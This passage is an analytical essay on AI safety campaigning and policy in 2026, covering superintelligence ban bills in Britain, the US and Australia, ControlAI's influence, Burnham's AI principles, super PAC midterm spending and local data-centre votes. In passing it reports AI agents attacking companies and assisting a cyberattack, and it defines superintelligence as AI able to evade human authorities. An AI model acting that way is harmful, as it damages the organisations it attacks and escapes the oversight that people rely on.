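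These laws could still be hard to enforce. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. For the large developers with the heaviest duties, each fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law will probably work mainly by making companies publish plans that journalists and campaigners can hold them to.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, using a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or evade the human authorities responsible. It would also let the government monitor and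 restrict technologies that could lead to such a system.

This bill almost certainly wouldn't exist without ControlAI. Jacob Coxon's warning can't have prompted it, because by Miotti's account Coxon spoke out only three days before Sobel introduced the bill on 11 September, the date of the lawmakers' letter. ControlAI must have written the bill before he spoke out. The break-in at Hugging Face in July may have made it easier to find support.

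The bill has little chance of becoming law. On the day it was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it, although they were considering narrower measures on national security. Stan gave 13 November as the date for its second reading, when MPs debate a bill's main principles. If Lake's debate six days later was the first on the subject in the chamber, MPs can't have discussed the bill at any length on the 13th, and backbenchers' bills often run out of time this way.

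The government has been vague about a bill of its own. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords in November 2025 that he could not confirm the timing of any such bill. Asked again in July 2026, a minister pointed to a bill on "regulation for growth" and to AISI's work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Burnham announced his plans for AI at the end of November, 10 Downing Street listed a new Cabinet committee, international talks and money for testing, but no law on advanced AI.

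Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed superintelligence ban in early September and introduced it on the 23rd. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Miotti says ControlAI had been sharing its own draft with both parties in Congress. ControlAI may have helped make a ban seem respectable, but Sanders and Casar evidently didn't just adopt its text, since their bill also includes a pause.

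The bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Casar will then belong to a Democratic majority in the House, which could at least give the bill a hearing. To become law, it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who told the United Nations that week that the US rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI".

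An Australian bill suggests that such proposals can appear without ControlAI's briefings. On 7 September, Andrew Gee, an independent member of parliament, proposed shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI and a moratorium on new AI data centres, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026). Australia isn't among the countries where ControlAI says it has briefed lawmakers, but PauseAI has volunteers there, so the bill doesn't show that such proposals appear without any campaigning. Like Sobel's bill, Gee's lacks government backing.

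### What changed the British prime minister's mind

AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. He set out four principles: humans must stay in control, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public good. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027.

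The prime minister, Andy Burnham, attributed this to conversations with the leading AI companies, advice from AISI and talks with other leaders, according to a transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI had written to him the day before that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain". A cyberattack had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the government believes AI tools assisted it. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted in The Week, thought it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

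In their September letter, the lawmakers asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he said the same month that AI would be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. Campaigners can cite this as evidence of their influence, but Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay came in the same month. Burnham's principles also point to other influences. He suggested placing independent experts inside AI companies, as Amodei had, and he did not propose a ban. Byrne said the principles also echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier.

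ControlAI may still have made it easier for Burnham to speak. A prime minister risks less by warning about AI when more than 100 lawmakers have already done so and MPs from several parties are asking him to go further. That would fit PauseAI's view that politicians fear being wrong alone. The effect is plausible but hard to detect, because Burnham could have been influenced without noticing.

AISI's letter seems to have had more direct influence on the prime minister than years of campaigning. This is good evidence that research can influence a government, but AISI is part of the government and can write to him as an official adviser. An independent institute such as METR could reach the same conclusion and still wait months for a meeting.

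### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs and related groups spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First wants regulation with stronger safeguards. Unlike PauseAI or ControlAI, it does not try to stop companies from building more powerful AI, and some of its money comes from people who run one of those companies.

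| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Most expensive setback | Darline Graham, South Carolina | Alex Bores, New York |

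The spending and win counts come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published days after the vote. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a much lower total of $79 million, from a tracker that counts only spending on House and Senate seats. The larger figures probably include other races and costs. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on the election for governor of Florida.

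Anthropic's $20 million went to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. The condition may make less difference than it seems, because if the gift paid for staff and advertising about legislation, Public First could spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

#### The fight over Alex Bores

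Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second. Sledge found from official filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race.

The super PAC Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of defeating one legislator to frighten the rest. Bores's defeat could have discouraged other politicians from writing AI laws, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. The race also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

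#### What the November results show

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The biggest exception came in the final weeks, when two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

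Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. These wins may matter more than the totals, because both men know how to get an AI bill through a legislature. But both might have won without Public First, since Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, including in places where neither network spent anything, and Wiener ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco.

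Some candidates accepted industry money and still supported regulation. In Florida, Byron Donalds benefited from Leading the Future's advertisements and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. This suggests that voters' opinions matter more to these politicians than who pays for advertisements.

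Blocking a law in Congress is easier than passing one, so the new House majority may help campaigners most by stopping a federal law that would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A ban on superintelligence would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

### What data-centre opponents achieved

On midterm election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, presumably using a different definition. Local opposition has also stopped individual projects, a much more concrete result than anything the campaigners against superintelligence have achieved.

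The comparison is useful because the two movements sometimes want the same thing. AI companies need data centres to train more powerful models, so a town that refuses one could slow the companies down a little. The Australian bill combines both demands, and ControlAI's proposed kill switch would let a British minister shut down data centres.

A data centre is a much easier target for a campaign than superintelligence. Residents can vote on a data centre themselves, while a campaign about extinction risk has to persuade a national government to restrict something that doesn't exist yet. A town that keeps out a data centre also gets what it wanted even if other towns accept one, whereas a country that bans superintelligence is no safer if another country builds it. For the same reason, blocking a data centre does little to reduce AI risk if the company builds it in the next county.

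The opponents also want different things. Michael McCormack, an Australian member of parliament with three data centres proposed in his home town, told the Cowra Guardian that he wanted a pause to consider water and power, concerns that have little to do with superintelligence.

Still, the local votes support PauseAI's argument that organised voters matter. Data-centre opponents had a decision that local people could influence and a deadline for doing so. The nearest equivalent for PauseAI would be an amendment that MPs are about to vote on, where 20 letters to an undecided MP might count for more than 10,000 signatures on a general appeal.

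### Have campaigns made AI partisan?

AI became a more partisan issue in the United States in 2026, at least during the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats campaigned against technology billionaires and data centres. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas Democrats would print. Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction in his victory speech, accusing "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning about the danger of their own products.

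AI safety groups probably didn't cause most of this partisan split. ControlAI and FLI have worked hard to find allies in both parties, while industry donors gave much more to Republicans. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone. A Democrat whose opponent received that money had a good reason to attack AI companies, even if no campaigner had contacted her. Trump's rejection of guardrails also encouraged Republicans to oppose new rules.

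The parties are not neatly divided on AI, however. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Vice President J.D. Vance told companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein". Both super PAC networks have a branch for each party. The ban is more partisan than testing or transparency, since Sanders and Casar are both on the left. If no Republican supports the ban when they reintroduce it, FLI's claim to have united left and right will look much weaker.

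In Britain the issue has remained fairly cross-party. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians signed the September letter, and Lake belongs to the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Burnham praised his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak for founding AISI. ControlAI deserves some of the credit because it sought supporters in every party, but British parties have also had no comparable influx of AI money to quarrel over.

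### How to separate campaigns from events

Most of the largest political changes came within a few months of one another in 2026, when AI agents were attacking companies, researchers were resigning and company heads were asking for rules. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ControlAI had given the same warnings in 2025 without getting a bill, so events clearly mattered. It is unclear whether these events would have led to the same proposals without campaigners ready to use them.

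ControlAI already has some useful evidence, because it knows when each lawmaker signed its statement and the September letter. The number of signatories to the statement hardly changed between early May and the end of July, two weeks after the news from Hugging Face. The incident therefore doesn't seem to have brought in many signatures by itself, unless ControlAI was slow to update the number. In September more than 70 lawmakers supported a ban within three days of Coxon's warning. ControlAI deserves more of the credit if most of them had agreed to sign before he spoke, but if nearly all agreed afterwards, the letter might have had far fewer names without him.

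Researchers could also use parliamentary records to count how often lawmakers mention the Hugging Face incident, Coxon, Amodei or AISI, and compare those whom ControlAI had briefed with those it hadn't. They could search the records for phrases from campaigners' briefings, which would show where politicians got their arguments. But a politician who had already made up her mind might use a campaigner's notes just to save time.

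Common Dreams quotes investor Greg Jensen's gloomier explanation, that governments will do nothing "until the AI starts killing people". Burnham's response partly contradicts him, since a cyberattack that took services offline led to a Cabinet committee and a plan for talks, though not yet to a law. Jensen's view would look stronger if serious incidents kept leading only to announcements, whatever campaigners did in between.

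A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. ControlAI has met only about one in nine British legislators, so it could choose 400 it hasn't met, invite a random 200 to briefings this year and leave the rest until next year. Researchers would compare everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone left waiting, because legislators who accept are probably more interested to begin with. They should measure speeches and votes, not signatures on ControlAI's own statement. If 8% of the invited group and 2% of the waiting group publicly supported a ban after a year, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

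The trial would be even more informative if another major incident happened during the year. Both groups would see the same news and hear the same warnings from company heads. If the invited lawmakers responded much more strongly, the briefings would have prepared them to act on events, as ControlAI hopes. If both groups responded equally, the incident would probably have prompted the same response without ControlAI.
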